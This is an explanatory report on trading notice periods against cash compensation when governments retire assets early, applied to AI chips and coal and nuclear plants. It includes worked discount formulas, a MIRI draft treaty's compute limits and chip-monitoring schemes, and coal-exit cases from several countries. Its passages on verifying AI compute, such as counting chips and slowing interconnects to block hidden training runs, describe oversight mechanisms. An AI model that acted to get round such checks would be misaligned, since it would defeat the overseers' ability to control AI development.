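# Notice Periods and Cash Compensation in Retiring Fast-Depreciating Assets: Power Plants and AI Chips

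## Notice, cash and the proposals to consolidate AI chips

Governments sometimes order owners to shut down lawful, working equipment before it wears out. Coal plants and nuclear reactors are the best-known cases. The state can pay the owners for their losses, announce the closure years ahead so they can keep earning until then, or combine the two. Coal and nuclear exits often relied on years of notice instead of money.

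AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, are the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence models. They lose their value in years, while power plants take decades. Giving owners notice should therefore be a good substitute for paying them cash, since a short delay would let them earn much of what the chip will ever earn. But some people who want to restrict AI chips want to do it almost immediately, because of what somebody could build with them during the delay.

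### A machine with four years left

Suppose a factory owns a machine that will earn $40,000 next year after running costs, then $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 in the three years after that. From then on it will cost more to run than it earns, and it will have no scrap value. The machine's *remaining value* is the present value of the operating profit it would still earn without a restriction, plus any resale value. Ignoring interest, that is $100,000.

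The four years are the machine's *economic life*, the period over which it earns more than it costs to run. The factory's accountants might write it off over six years (its accounting life), and it might physically keep running for fifteen. Neither of these longer periods is a good guide to what a closure would cost the owner.

Now suppose the government decides to shut the machine down. It can do so today and pay the owner $100,000 in *cash compensation*, which is money from the state for value lost through the closure. Or it can set a later date and pay nothing. The *notice period* is the time between the announcement and the date the closure takes effect, and the *covered share* is the fraction of the machine's remaining value that the owner earns during that period. With two years of notice, the owner earns $70,000, a covered share of 70%, and loses $30,000. The third option is to give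 two years of notice and also pay the owner the missing $30,000. This *top-up payment* is cash for the part of the loss that notice doesn't cover.

| Thousands of dollars | Owner earns | State pays | Owner loses | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close now, pay in full | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Close in two years, pay nothing | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Close in two years, pay the difference | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
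| Close in four years, pay nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two years is half of the machine's remaining life but covers 70% of its value, because the machine earns more in the earlier years. If it earned $25,000 every year, two years would cover only half of its value.

### Who bears the loss, and how big it is

The values in the last column of the table depend only on the closing date, whether or not the state pays. This is easy to miss because people use "cost" to mean two different things.

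Cash compensation moves a loss from owners to taxpayers. The loss comes from stopping a machine whose output was still worth more than the inputs used to make it. Closing it today eliminates $100,000 of net output, whether or not the state pays. Refusing to compensate the owner saves the treasury $100,000 but saves the country roughly nothing, because the owner bears the loss instead. Operating profit is only a rough measure of the lost output, since customers often value a product at more than they pay for it. Raising tax money also has costs of its own.

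Notice is different in kind because it preserves the machine's output, along with any harm the machine does. Suppose the machine leaks solvent, causing $25,000 of damage a year to the neighbors. Its output is worth more than the damage in the first two years and less in the last two. The best time to close it is therefore after two years, whether or not the owner gets the $30,000 top-up.

If the damage were instead $60,000 a year, the machine should stop today. A government short of money might still prefer to give a year's notice, because that would cut the compensation bill by $40,000 and the damage probably wouldn't show up in its budget. The neighbors would then suffer $60,000 of damage to preserve $40,000 of output, leaving the country $20,000 worse off.

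Almost all the disagreement over AI chips is about how much damage continued unrestricted use would do. People who think another year of it is about as dangerous as the solvent leak will want long notice and little cash, while those who think it carries a real chance of catastrophe will want to end it first and settle compensation afterwards.

### What consolidation would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) belongs firmly to the second camp. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider human extinction a plausible result of building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task). The paper contains a full draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence,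 possibly for decades.

Part of the draft deals with training, which creates or changes an AI model, as opposed to inference, which runs a finished one. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. The ban on further training of existing models starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

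Developers were already exceeding these limits when the paper was written. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the paper's count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The leading laboratories would have to stop training new flagship models.

Owners would have to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, meaning a declared data center where inspectors or devices check what the chips are doing. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists, but a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system exceeds the limit. Owners could leave smaller sets where they are, provided that nobody links them together or uses them for banned training.

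Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly by working out how long a cheat would need. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 in less than three hours. Clusters of that size are frontier compute, large enough to train models at or near the strongest that exist, and their speed largely explains why Scher and colleagues have no interest in long notice for them. However, they deliberately set 10^24 below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, so a cluster that could break the rule in three hours would presumably need a good deal longer to build something dangerous.

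*Consolidation* means bringing chips into monitored facilities, either by moving them or by monitoring the site where they already are. The draft allows 120 days for this, and an appendix staggers the deadlines by cluster size. Owners would keep title to their chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if the operator can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment; otherwise, their chips would have to move. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would go to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The appendix gives no separate rule for clusters between the two sizes. Permitted inference would continue throughout, including on existing models too large to train under the new limits.

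### What an owner would lose

For most chips, then, consolidation would be a partial closure, because the owner would lose income from large training runs but keep income from inference. Any fair compensation would equal the amount by which the restriction reduces the chip's remaining value, which could be much less than the chip's price.

Several of the draft's smaller provisions would widen that gap. Owners would need approval for every transfer of chips, with 14 days' warning, and the coalition would normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, which would lower resale values. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data or perform calculations, to make hidden training harder. However, the United States and China could together cap the production of new chips, and the resulting scarcity would tend to narrow the gap by making old chips worth more.

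The provision for failed verification is the one that could ruin an owner financially. It requires the operator to switch off the chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing. The likelihood of such a shutdown depends on monitoring technology, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) had reviewed a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought inspectors could begin at once with simple measures such as visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras, but the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

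One of their more promising ideas is to put chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection out of it. The slow connection could carry text answers, but not the much heavier traffic that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. They judged that engineers with physical access to the site could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. If so, most data centers could keep selling inference under monitoring, and forced shutdowns would be the exception. Otherwise, consolidation would start to resemble immediate closure.

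The draft covers money only briefly and gives no prices or estimate of the total cost. Its commentary says the United States might carry out consolidation through the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. The appendix adds that governments could encourage consolidation by buying chips outright, housing them in monitored facilities while the owners keep control, or offering subsidized electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody secretly repairs them.

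The appendix also rates how useful each method would be for consolidating clusters of different sizes. It rates storage and compensation programs as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents but gives them no mark for clusters of 10,000 or more. The draft therefore treats cash mainly as a way to get small holders to come forward. That makes sense in a document about verification, because large data centers are easy to find whether or not their owners come forward. But according to the draft, the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so most of the value at stake belongs to owners for whom it has no payment plan beyond the remark about takings.

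### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has adopted this plan or anything like it. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not exist, and they sketched a six-stage path that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and information exchanges. Negotiations over training limits and chip consolidation come only in the third stage.

Talks between the United States and China are still near the start of that path. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (superintelligence is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI) and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

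Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described a narrower, concrete commitment that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training or on the chips that either country keeps at home. The chip measures in that story are American restrictions on what Chinese buyers can purchase or rent abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

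The laboratories have gone further than the governments, at least on paper. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

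Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of its rival Anthropic, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. His principles include outside testing and a speed limit to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

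These limits would apply to models and the pace of research. A laboratory that stopped at a limit would keep its data centers where they are and could use the idle chips for inference. Its frontier compute would probably still lose some value, because its most demanding use would be paused. If the laboratories had agreed to the limit voluntarily, they would have no obvious claim to compensation from the state for that loss.

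## Calculating how much money a notice period replaces

Two years of notice covered 70% of the remaining value of the factory's machine, without counting interest. If the owner discounts future profit at 8% a year, the machine's four years of profit are worth about $86,000 today instead of $100,000, and two years of notice cover 73% of that. The share rises because discounting reduces the value of later profits most, and the owner loses the profits from the last two years.

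The same calculation works for any asset whose future profit can be estimated. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) compares the ways a government can soften a change in the law and observes that every delay gives owners the same relief as some amount of cash. The amount depends on how long the asset has left.

### Deriving the covered share

Take an asset that earns the same operating profit, A, every year. It has L years of economic life left and will be worth nothing at the end. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that the owner could get from other investments of similar risk. A dollar that arrives in t years is then worth e^(−rt) dollars today, where e is about 2.718. (This assumes that profit and interest arrive continuously instead of once a year, which keeps the formulas short and changes the results very little.)

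Adding up the discounted profit from today until year L gives the remaining value:

remaining value = A × (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

An owner with T years of notice collects the same stream of profit, but only until year T:

value earned during notice = A × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Dividing the second line by the first gives the covered share. A and the r underneath cancel out:

covered share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (1 − e^(−rL))

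If the state pays on the day of the announcement, the top-up payment is remaining value × (1 − covered share). If it pays at the deadline, it has to multiply that amount by e^(rT) to leave the owner equally well off. Collins (2000), in *Methods of Determining Amortization Periods for Non-Conforming Uses*, describes a similar combination of notice and payment for American zoning, in which a city would shorten a business's notice and pay for its building's remaining useful life. She knew of no city that had tried it.

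Many assets earn less each year. If profit falls at a steady rate d, the profit in year t is A × e^(−dt), and its value today is A × e^(−(r+d)t). The same formulas therefore apply with r + d in place of r, so falling profit raises the covered share just as a higher discount rate does.

### A power plant and a chip

Suppose a power plant earns $100 million a year and has 40 years left, and a chip earns $10,000 a year and has four years left. Both owners use a discount rate of 8%. The profit figures are invented and don't affect the covered shares.

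For the plant, rL is 0.08 × 40 = 3.2, and e^(−3.2) is 0.041. Its remaining value is $100 million × 0.959 / 0.08, or about $1.2 billion. With ten years of notice, rT is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is 0.449, so the notice covers 0.551 / 0.959, or 57%, of that value.

For the chip, rL is 0.32 and e^(−0.32) is 0.726, so the remaining value is $10,000 × 0.274 / 0.08, or about $34,200. One year of notice covers 28% of that value (0.077 / 0.274), and two years cover 54% (0.148 / 0.274).

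Two years' notice gives the chip's owner a covered share of 54%. For the plant's owner to get the same share, the notice period T would have to be −ln(1 − 0.540 × 0.959) / 0.08, or about 9.1 years. One year's notice for the chip corresponds to about 3.9 years for the plant.

| Notice period | Plant, 40 years left | Chip, 4 years left, level profit | Chip, 4 years left, falling profit |
|---|---|---|---|
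| 120 days | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 1 year | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| 2 years | 15% | 54% | 68% |
| 3 years | 22% | 78% | 87% |
| 4 years | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 57% | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses d = 0.30, which means that profit drops by about 26% each year. This rate is an illustration based on projected revenue for an AI data center. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data center whose operator replaces the chips every four years. It estimates that revenue would be nearly $200 million a month when the data center first reaches full capacity and could fall into the tens of millions before the chips are replaced. For example, a fall from $200 million to $60 million over four years is a rate of 0.30. Profit would fall faster than revenue because the electricity bill doesn't fall with rental prices.

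The first row uses the 120 days that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows for consolidation. Owners could still sell inference from monitored chips, so the percentages in that row apply only to the income that monitoring would take away. These percentages are probably too low for a new chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data center mostly trains models when its chips are new and moves to inference as they age. If so, a ban on large training runs removes income mainly from a chip's early years, and a given notice period covers a larger share of the lost income.

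The date of the top-up payment matters more for plants than for chips. After ten years of notice, the plant's owner is still short by $511 million in today's money. If the state waits until the deadline to pay, it owes about $1.14 billion, almost as much as the $1.2 billion it would pay to close the plant now. By this measure, notice mostly postpones the payment, because a plant with 30 good years left is worth nearly as much as one with 40. After two years of notice, the chip's owner is short by $15,700 in today's money, or $18,500 if the state pays at the deadline, compared with $34,200 for immediate closure. Notice reduces the chip payment a lot by either measure because the chip ages so much in two years.

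### The discount rate and the life that is left

Some inputs affect the top-up payment much more than others, and those inputs differ between plants and chips. The next table changes one input at a time and shows the resulting payment in today's money.

| | Plant, 10 years' notice | Chip, 1 year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, 8% | 57% covered, top-up $511 million | 28% covered, top-up $24,600 |
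| Discount rate 4% | 41% covered, top-up $1,171 million | 27% covered, top-up $27,200 |
| Discount rate 12% | 70% covered, top-up $244 million | 30% covered, top-up $22,300 |
| A quarter less life left | 61% covered, top-up $448 million | 36% covered, top-up $17,100 |
| A quarter more life left | 56% covered, top-up $539 million | 23% covered, top-up $31,600 |

The plant's top-up depends mostly on the discount rate. Lowering the rate from 12% to 4% makes the top-up nearly five times as large, while adding or subtracting ten years of plant life changes it by about a tenth. The chip's payment depends mostly on how long the chip is expected to last. Assuming three years rather than five changes the payment by a factor of nearly two, but even if the owner and the government disagree widely about the discount rate, their figures differ by only a few thousand dollars.

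A low discount rate increases the payment to the owner, because it raises the remaining value and lowers the covered share. The rates used in practice fall in a fairly narrow range. Germany used 7.5% to value the lost profits of the energy company RWE, according to the European Commission (2024), which reviewed the calculation. The Dutch government used 9.1% for Hemweg, a coal plant in Amsterdam (European Commission, *Prohibition of coal for the production of electricity in the Netherlands*, 2020). For big technology companies, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 6% after inflation. All three are weighted average costs of capital, the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. Because the 6% rate excludes inflation, it is suitable only for profits in constant prices, and applying it to forecasts that include inflation would overstate the loss.

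### Resale, moving, debt and customers

The owner may be able to sell the asset at the deadline or use it for something the law still permits. Suppose the chip's owner has one year of notice and can then sell the chip to a monitored facility for $8,000. That $8,000 is worth about $7,400 today, so the top-up falls from $24,600 to about $17,200. A claim for four years of profit plus today's resale price would count much of the same money twice, because the chip's market price already reflects the profit that buyers expect to make with it. Only the price the chip would fetch at the end of the four years should be added to the profit.

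Notice hardly reduces moving costs, however. A $2,000 bill for moving the chip still costs the owner about $1,850 in today's money if it comes a year later. The chip also earns nothing while it is in transit, and three months offline would cost the owner about 7% of its remaining value.

A chip that has already been bought loses 28% of its remaining value during a year offline, even if it stays in storage. Figures from studies of construction delays would understate this loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that opening a data center a year late reduces its lifetime value by only about 5.5%. That figure is lower because developers typically receive the chips at the end of construction, so a late project usually buys its chips late too.

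Debt changes who bears the loss but not its total. Suppose the owner of the $34,200 chip still owes $15,000 on it at 8% interest. With one year of notice, the chip earns $9,600 in today's money. All of it goes to the lender, who is still short by $5,400 if the owner has no other assets. With two years, the chip earns $18,500, which repays the lender in full and leaves the owner $3,500. That covers 54% of the chip's value but only 18% of the owner's stake. An owner with a lot of debt can therefore go bankrupt under a notice period that looks generous. Most of the large American operators pay for data centers mainly out of profits, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but some, such as Oracle, have borrowed most of the money.

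Customer contracts can also outlast the deadline. An owner who promised three years of computing but must stop after one may owe the customer damages, unless the contract excuses the owner when the law prevents delivery. These damages add to the lost profit, so a covered share based on profit alone leaves them out. The state could reimburse the owner or pay the customer directly, but it shouldn't do both. Long contracts also make the profit easier to estimate because they specify the price.

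### When notice is worth nothing

The yearly profit cancels out of the covered share, so the formula wrongly gives 57% even for a plant that loses money. An owner whose plant will never again earn more than it costs to run would close it anyway. The plant's remaining value is zero, so permission to keep running it for ten years is worth nothing, and the state has no lost profit to replace with cash.

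Öko-Institut's *Einordnung der geplanten Entschaedigungszahlungen fuer deutsche Braunkohlekraftwerke* makes roughly this argument about German lignite (brown coal) plants. Margins were so weak that owners had good reason to close plants as soon as they could cut staff and avoid major maintenance. The institute concluded that no foreseeable conditions would justify the planned flat-rate payment to LEAG, the main lignite company in eastern Germany. It thought the payment to RWE, LEAG's western counterpart, could be justified only under certain conditions.

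Electricity prices then rose from an average of €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. In a revised calculation, Germany claimed no lost profit for the RWE unit that closed at the end of 2020. According to the European Commission, Germany claimed €2.2 billion for eight units closing between the end of 2021 and early 2025.

Notice helps less when an owner is losing money now but expects to recover. If a chip will earn nothing for two years and $10,000 a year after that, it has a positive remaining value, but two years of notice cover none of it, so the owner needs either cash or a much later deadline.

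### One deadline for old and new units

Governments often prefer a single closing date because it is easy to explain, but owners of newer plants lose more under it. Suppose three plants each earn $100 million a year and must all close in ten years. The plant with ten years of operating life left loses nothing. The one with 20 years left has a covered share of 69% and loses $309 million in today's money, and the one with 40 years left loses $511 million.

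RWE's 16 units varied in age and remaining book value. Thirteen opened between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, and by the company's accounting the 14 oldest would have been fully written off when they closed. The two newest opened in 2012 and would still have had about €570 million on the books at their closing date in 2030.

Chip owners would see the same pattern over a much shorter period. One year of notice covers 100% for a chip with one year left, 52% for a chip with two years left and 28% for a chip with four. Owners of the newest chips therefore need the longest notice, but regulators worried about frontier compute would want to restrict those chips first. A schedule based on danger would thus tend to give these owners the shortest notice.

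The Netherlands closed Hemweg, its most polluting coal plant, almost at once and gave the other four five to ten years' notice. The government argued that the notice period was "compensation in kind" for their owners, because they could keep making profits or convert to another fuel. Hemweg's owner had received no such period, so the government paid it cash.

### Checking the calculation

A government that offers only notice can avoid valuing every asset, which Kaplow counts as an advantage of delay over cash. If it also promises top-up payments, someone has to calculate the payment for each owner, and someone else should check the calculation. The European Commission's review of the RWE payment is a good model for that check. The Commission has to approve such payments because an excessive one would be an illegal subsidy, and it had many doubts about Germany's first calculation.

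It questioned whether the plants would really have run for another 48 to 70 years without the closure law, at least without expensive upgrades. At a discount rate of 7.5% and with level profit, extending a plant's life from 48 to 70 years raises its value today by only about 2%. Whether the plant would have stayed open past the deadline at all matters more. The Dutch calculation for Hemweg handled this well by counting profit only up to the point where the owner admitted that the plant would need considerable new investment.

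The next step is to deduct costs. Germany first deducted only the variable costs of mining the lignite, which overstated the lost profits. Its revised version also deducted fixed mining costs. The Dutch subtracted each year's operating costs, corporation tax and investment from the plant's expected sales margin. They then adjusted the total for the cost of dismissing staff and the owner's tax benefit from writing off the plant early. For a chip, the equivalent deductions would be electricity, maintenance, staff and any rent the owner could stop paying. The purchase price would not be deducted, because the owner has already spent it.

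Prices should be recent and, if possible, come from a real market. Germany replaced projections from 2018 with futures prices from just before each closure, or from late 2022 for units that were still running. It also counted lost profits for less than three years after each unit closed, roughly how far ahead a power company can sell its electricity. For closures more than three years after the award, EU guidelines normally require a way to update the calculation. Three years is most of a chip's life, so a payment for chips would need updating much sooner.

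Another solution is to fix the formula now and fill in the prices later. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes such an arrangement, in which Germany first covers LEAG's extra costs from early closure, and a formula calculates the lost profits when the plants actually close. European Newsroom reports that the first part is €1.2 billion regardless of the exit date, and that up to €550 million more is subject to conditions.

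Closures can also change prices. Germany estimated that electricity in 2026 would have been 3.2% cheaper if the plants had stayed open, and it used that lower price to calculate what the plants would have earned. Similarly, a large restriction on AI chips could make the remaining chips scarce. An owner might then earn more from a chip during the notice period than they would have without the restriction, and a top-up should account for that.

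Compensation and profits need to be discounted in the same way before they are compared. In present value, the compensation Germany agreed to pay RWE is €1.7 billion, less than the €2.2 billion of profit in the revised calculation. Without discounting, the compensation is larger than the profit, at €2.6 billion against €2.3 billion, because discounting reduces the compensation more, as it is spread over more years.

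A reviewer should also ask for figures for each unit and for a test of how the result changes with the assumptions. The first German submission gave figures for only two units and included no such test. The Commission later ran a simple one itself. It excluded the 2026 profits, which were the least certain, and found that the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the payment.

Equipment that an owner buys after the announcement shouldn't normally count, because owners could otherwise increase their own compensation by buying more. Collins reports that American zoning authorities generally exclude investments that a business makes after the rule changes.

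Finally, the reviewer should check whether the calculation measures lost value or past spending. Zoning boards often ask how long a business needs to recover its investment. Collins gives the example of a repair shop with $114,285 of equipment cost still to recover, $30,000 of yearly income and a required return of 15%. Her formula and table give six years, but her text gives four, which is about what you get by dividing the cost by the income and ignoring the return. The equipment has only four years left for tax purposes. If that is also its economic life, the owner would not have recovered the cost plus the required return even without the closure, and four years of notice would cover all the value the closure could take away.

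In a Texas case that she also describes, a board gave a lead smelter six years to recover an investment of about $857,000. It assumed a yearly income of 15% of the investment, or $128,571, and divided the investment by that income. But if the owner needs a 15% return, that return takes up the whole income, and nothing is left to repay the investment, however long the period is.

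## What coal and nuclear exits paid for different lengths of notice

Coal and nuclear exits since 2000 only partly fit the idthat governments treat notice as a substitute for cash, paying more to owners who get less notice. Owners who had to close within weeks usually got cash, and many who had ten years or more got nothing. But Alberta and Germany gave some coal owners more than a decade of notice and also paid them large sums.

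### One Dutch law, three deadlines

The Netherlands offers the best comparison because one law gave broadly similar plants very different deadlines. The law, adopted on 11 December 2019, bans burning coal for electricity. Plants that turned less than 44% of their fuel's energy into electricity had to stop burning coal by 1 January 2020, according to the European Commission, unless they could also burn biomass or supply renewable heat. Less efficient plants that could do either had until the end of 2024, and more efficient plants have until the end of 2029.

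Only Hemweg was in the first group. Its owner, Vattenfall, had three weeks of formal notice but probably expected the law sooner, because the Commission was already asking the Dutch government about it in June. Nine days after adopting the law, the government granted Vattenfall €52.5 million, or about €81,000 for each of Hemweg's 650 megawatts of capacity.

RWE's Amer plant opened in 1993, a year before Hemweg. RWE got five years of notice and no cash. It sued, at first for €62 million, and lost. Even with five years of notice, RWE initially claimed more than Vattenfall accepted for closing Hemweg at once. But RWE's figure was an opening claim in a lawsuit, and Vattenfall's covered profits only up to Hemweg's next big investment.

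Amer is also a poor example of notice replacing cash. According to the appeal court in The Hague (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025), the plant already ran on about 80% biomass when the law passed, and the state had supported its conversion with €2.3 billion. The ban mostly took away the option of going back to coal.

The three modern Dutch plants, with ten years of notice and no cash, are a better example. One of them, the Onyx plant in Rotterdam, opened in 2015. Suppose it had an economic life of 40 years, so that 35 were left at the start of 2020. At 9.1%, the discount rate that the Dutch used for Hemweg, its covered share is:

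(1 − e^(−0.091 × 10)) / (1 − e^(−0.091 × 35)) = 0.597 / 0.959 = 62%

Amer's technical life ran to 2033, 13 years after 2020. An all-coal plant with 13 years left and five years of notice would have had a covered share of 53%. The modern plant loses 25 years of operation, compared with eight for the old one, but its owner keeps a larger share of its value because profits from the 2040s are worth very little in 2020.

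Two years later the government tried to pay to shorten this notice. S&P Global (2021) reports that the government agreed to pay Onyx's owner, the investment firm Riverstone, up to €212.5 million to close the plant within two months of meeting certain conditions. That is up to €291,000 per megawatt for giving up about eight years of legal coal burning. If the maximum payment was a fair price for eight years of constant annual profit, the plant was earning about €37 million a year. The 25 years after 2030, which the 2019 law took away without compensation, would then have been worth about another €180 million in 2022.

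The owners of the other two modern plants can also receive compensation, but for a different restriction. Early in 2022 the state temporarily limited production at coal plants. The climate minister, Rob Jetten, told parliament in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister* (Leijten and Jetten, 2022) that compensation for that limit was separate from the dispute over the 2030 ban. According to MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026), RWE can receive €331.8 million for its Eemshaven plant and Uniper €165.3 million for its plant, MPP3.

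The combined amount is more than nine times what Vattenfall received for closing Hemweg permanently. The limit was brief, but it applied when electricity prices were exceptionally high. The two plants received half a billion euros for a few months of lost production in 2022, but nothing for the production they lose after 2029.

### Alberta paid for book value

Canada's federal government regulated coal plants by age and did not compensate their owners. The *Coal-fired electricity generation regulations* generally let a unit run for 50 years before it had to meet an emissions limit set at the level of an efficient gas plant. Units that opened before 1975 had to meet the limit by the end of 2019 at the latest, and those that opened from 1975 to 1985 by the end of 2029, even if they were not yet 50 years old.

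A unit from 1974, for example, lost five years of operation. The rules date from 2012, so its owner had about seven years of notice, out of the twelve years the unit would otherwise have kept running. At a discount rate of 8%, those seven years account for about 70% of the unit's remaining value.

In November 2015, Alberta announced a stricter rule that would end all emissions from coal power by 2030. The province had 18 coal units and expected at least 12 of them to retire by then anyway. Federal rules would have let the other six run until dates between 2036 and 2061, according to the Government of Canada's *Statement of Defence* (2020), filed in a trade dispute with a mining company.

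A year after the announcement, the three owners of those six units signed agreements with the province. Capital Power would receive C$52.4 million a year for 14 years, according to Mining Weekly's *Alberta to pay coal power producers C$1.1bn to transition away from coal*. Capkun's (2016) *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta* reports that TransAlta would get C$39.9 million a year and ATCO C$4.7 million.

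News reports put Alberta's total coal phase-out payments at either C$1.1 billion or C$1.36 billion. IISD's *Alberta coal phase out* explains that the larger figure is the sum of the payments as the province makes them, while the smaller one is in 2016 dollars. A discount rate of 3% accounts for the difference. At 8%, the payments would have been worth only about C$800 million in 2016, but a provincial government's promise is much safer than a power plant's profits, which supports using a lower rate.

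WRI's *Alberta, Canada* puts the province's generating capacity at 16.4 gigawatts in 2016, and the six units made up 16% of it. The payment was therefore roughly C$420,000 per megawatt in 2016 money, or just under €300,000.

TransAlta's agreement with the Government of Alberta (2016) bases compensation on a unit's book value, which is roughly what the owner has spent on it and not yet written off. Keephills 3, the newest unit, had 45 years left in 2016, and 31 of them fell after 2030, so the province multiplied its book value by 31/45, or 69%. It took off 20% for parts that the owner could reuse (10% for older, less efficient designs). It then discounted the result from 2030 back to 2016 at 3% a year, which multiplies it by 0.66. TransAlta and its partner in the unit were therefore due about 36% of its book value.

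The covered-share formula gives a different result. At a discount rate of 8%, 14 years of notice out of 45 cover 69% of the unit's remaining value. That leaves 31% uncovered, or 25% after the same deduction for reusable parts. The next table makes the same comparison for the four units in TransAlta's agreement.

| Unit | Federal end date | Alberta's rule, share of book value | Formula at 5%, share of remaining value | Formula at 8%, share of remaining value |
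|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheerness 1 | 2036 | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Sheerness 2 | 2040 | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Genesee 3 | 2055 | 34% | 33% | 24% |
| Keephills 3 | 2061 | 36% | 35% | 25% |

Alberta's simple rule gives almost exactly the same shares as the formula at a 5% discount rate. It is also much easier to apply, because it uses book values, which an auditor can check, and doesn't require anyone to forecast electricity prices for 2050.

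The weakness of basing compensation on book value is that it can be far from what a plant will still earn. When the companies signed, Alberta had more generating capacity than it needed, and electricity was cheap. Bankes (2016), in *Finally, a Plan (albeit drip-by-drip) to Phase Out Coal*, notes that forecasters expected the surplus to last for years. The units may therefore have been worth much less than their book value, in which case the province paid the companies more than they lost.

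The companies could also convert the plants to natural gas or build new gas plants on the sites, according to a witness who spoke for them in testimony published by openparliament.ca. The companies did not use all of their notice. According to the Government of Alberta's *Phasing out emissions from coal*, coal power in the province was due to end by early 2024, more than six years ahead of the deadline.

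### Britain had little left to compensate

The British government announced in November 2015 that it planned to end coal power by 2025. It confirmed the date in 2017 and later brought it forward to 1 October 2024. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed in September 2024 (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, 2024). Owners had almost nine years of notice and received no closure payment. The energy ministry's impact assessment, *The Future of Coal Generation in Great Britain* (BEIS, 2020), lists no such payment in its summary of costs. The main decisions in the ministry's *Early phase out of unabated coal generation in Great Britain* (BEIS, 2021) don't include one either.

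The owners had little to lose by then. According to the trade publication edie, the government expected coal capacity to fall from 13.8 gigawatts in 2017 to 1.5 gigawatts by 2025 because the plants were becoming unprofitable. Coal supplied less than 3% of the country's electricity in 2019. BEIS expected only 1.3 gigawatts to remain after the deadline even without a ban.

The government was partly responsible for this, because its carbon tax was one reason the plants were struggling, along with cheap gas, according to edie. Such a tax takes most of the profit, so a closure order a few years later takes very little. Compensation based on profits just before closure would miss the earlier loss. Whether that loss should count is debatable, because the tax charges owners for damage they had previously caused without paying.

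The government did keep to its existing contracts. Some coal plants had won agreements in the capacity market, which pays power stations to be available when demand is high, and the last of these agreements ran until 30 September 2024. BEIS therefore considered an earlier closure unfeasible and proposed a ban from 1 October 2024.

### Two kinds of coal in Germany

Germany's 2020 coal law requires all coal power to end by 2038. For lignite, the government negotiated a fixed sum with each of the two main owners, €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG (EU Reporter, *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure*, 2023). RWE's plants have a capacity of roughly 9 gigawatts and LEAG's roughly 6, so each company gets around €300,000 per megawatt.

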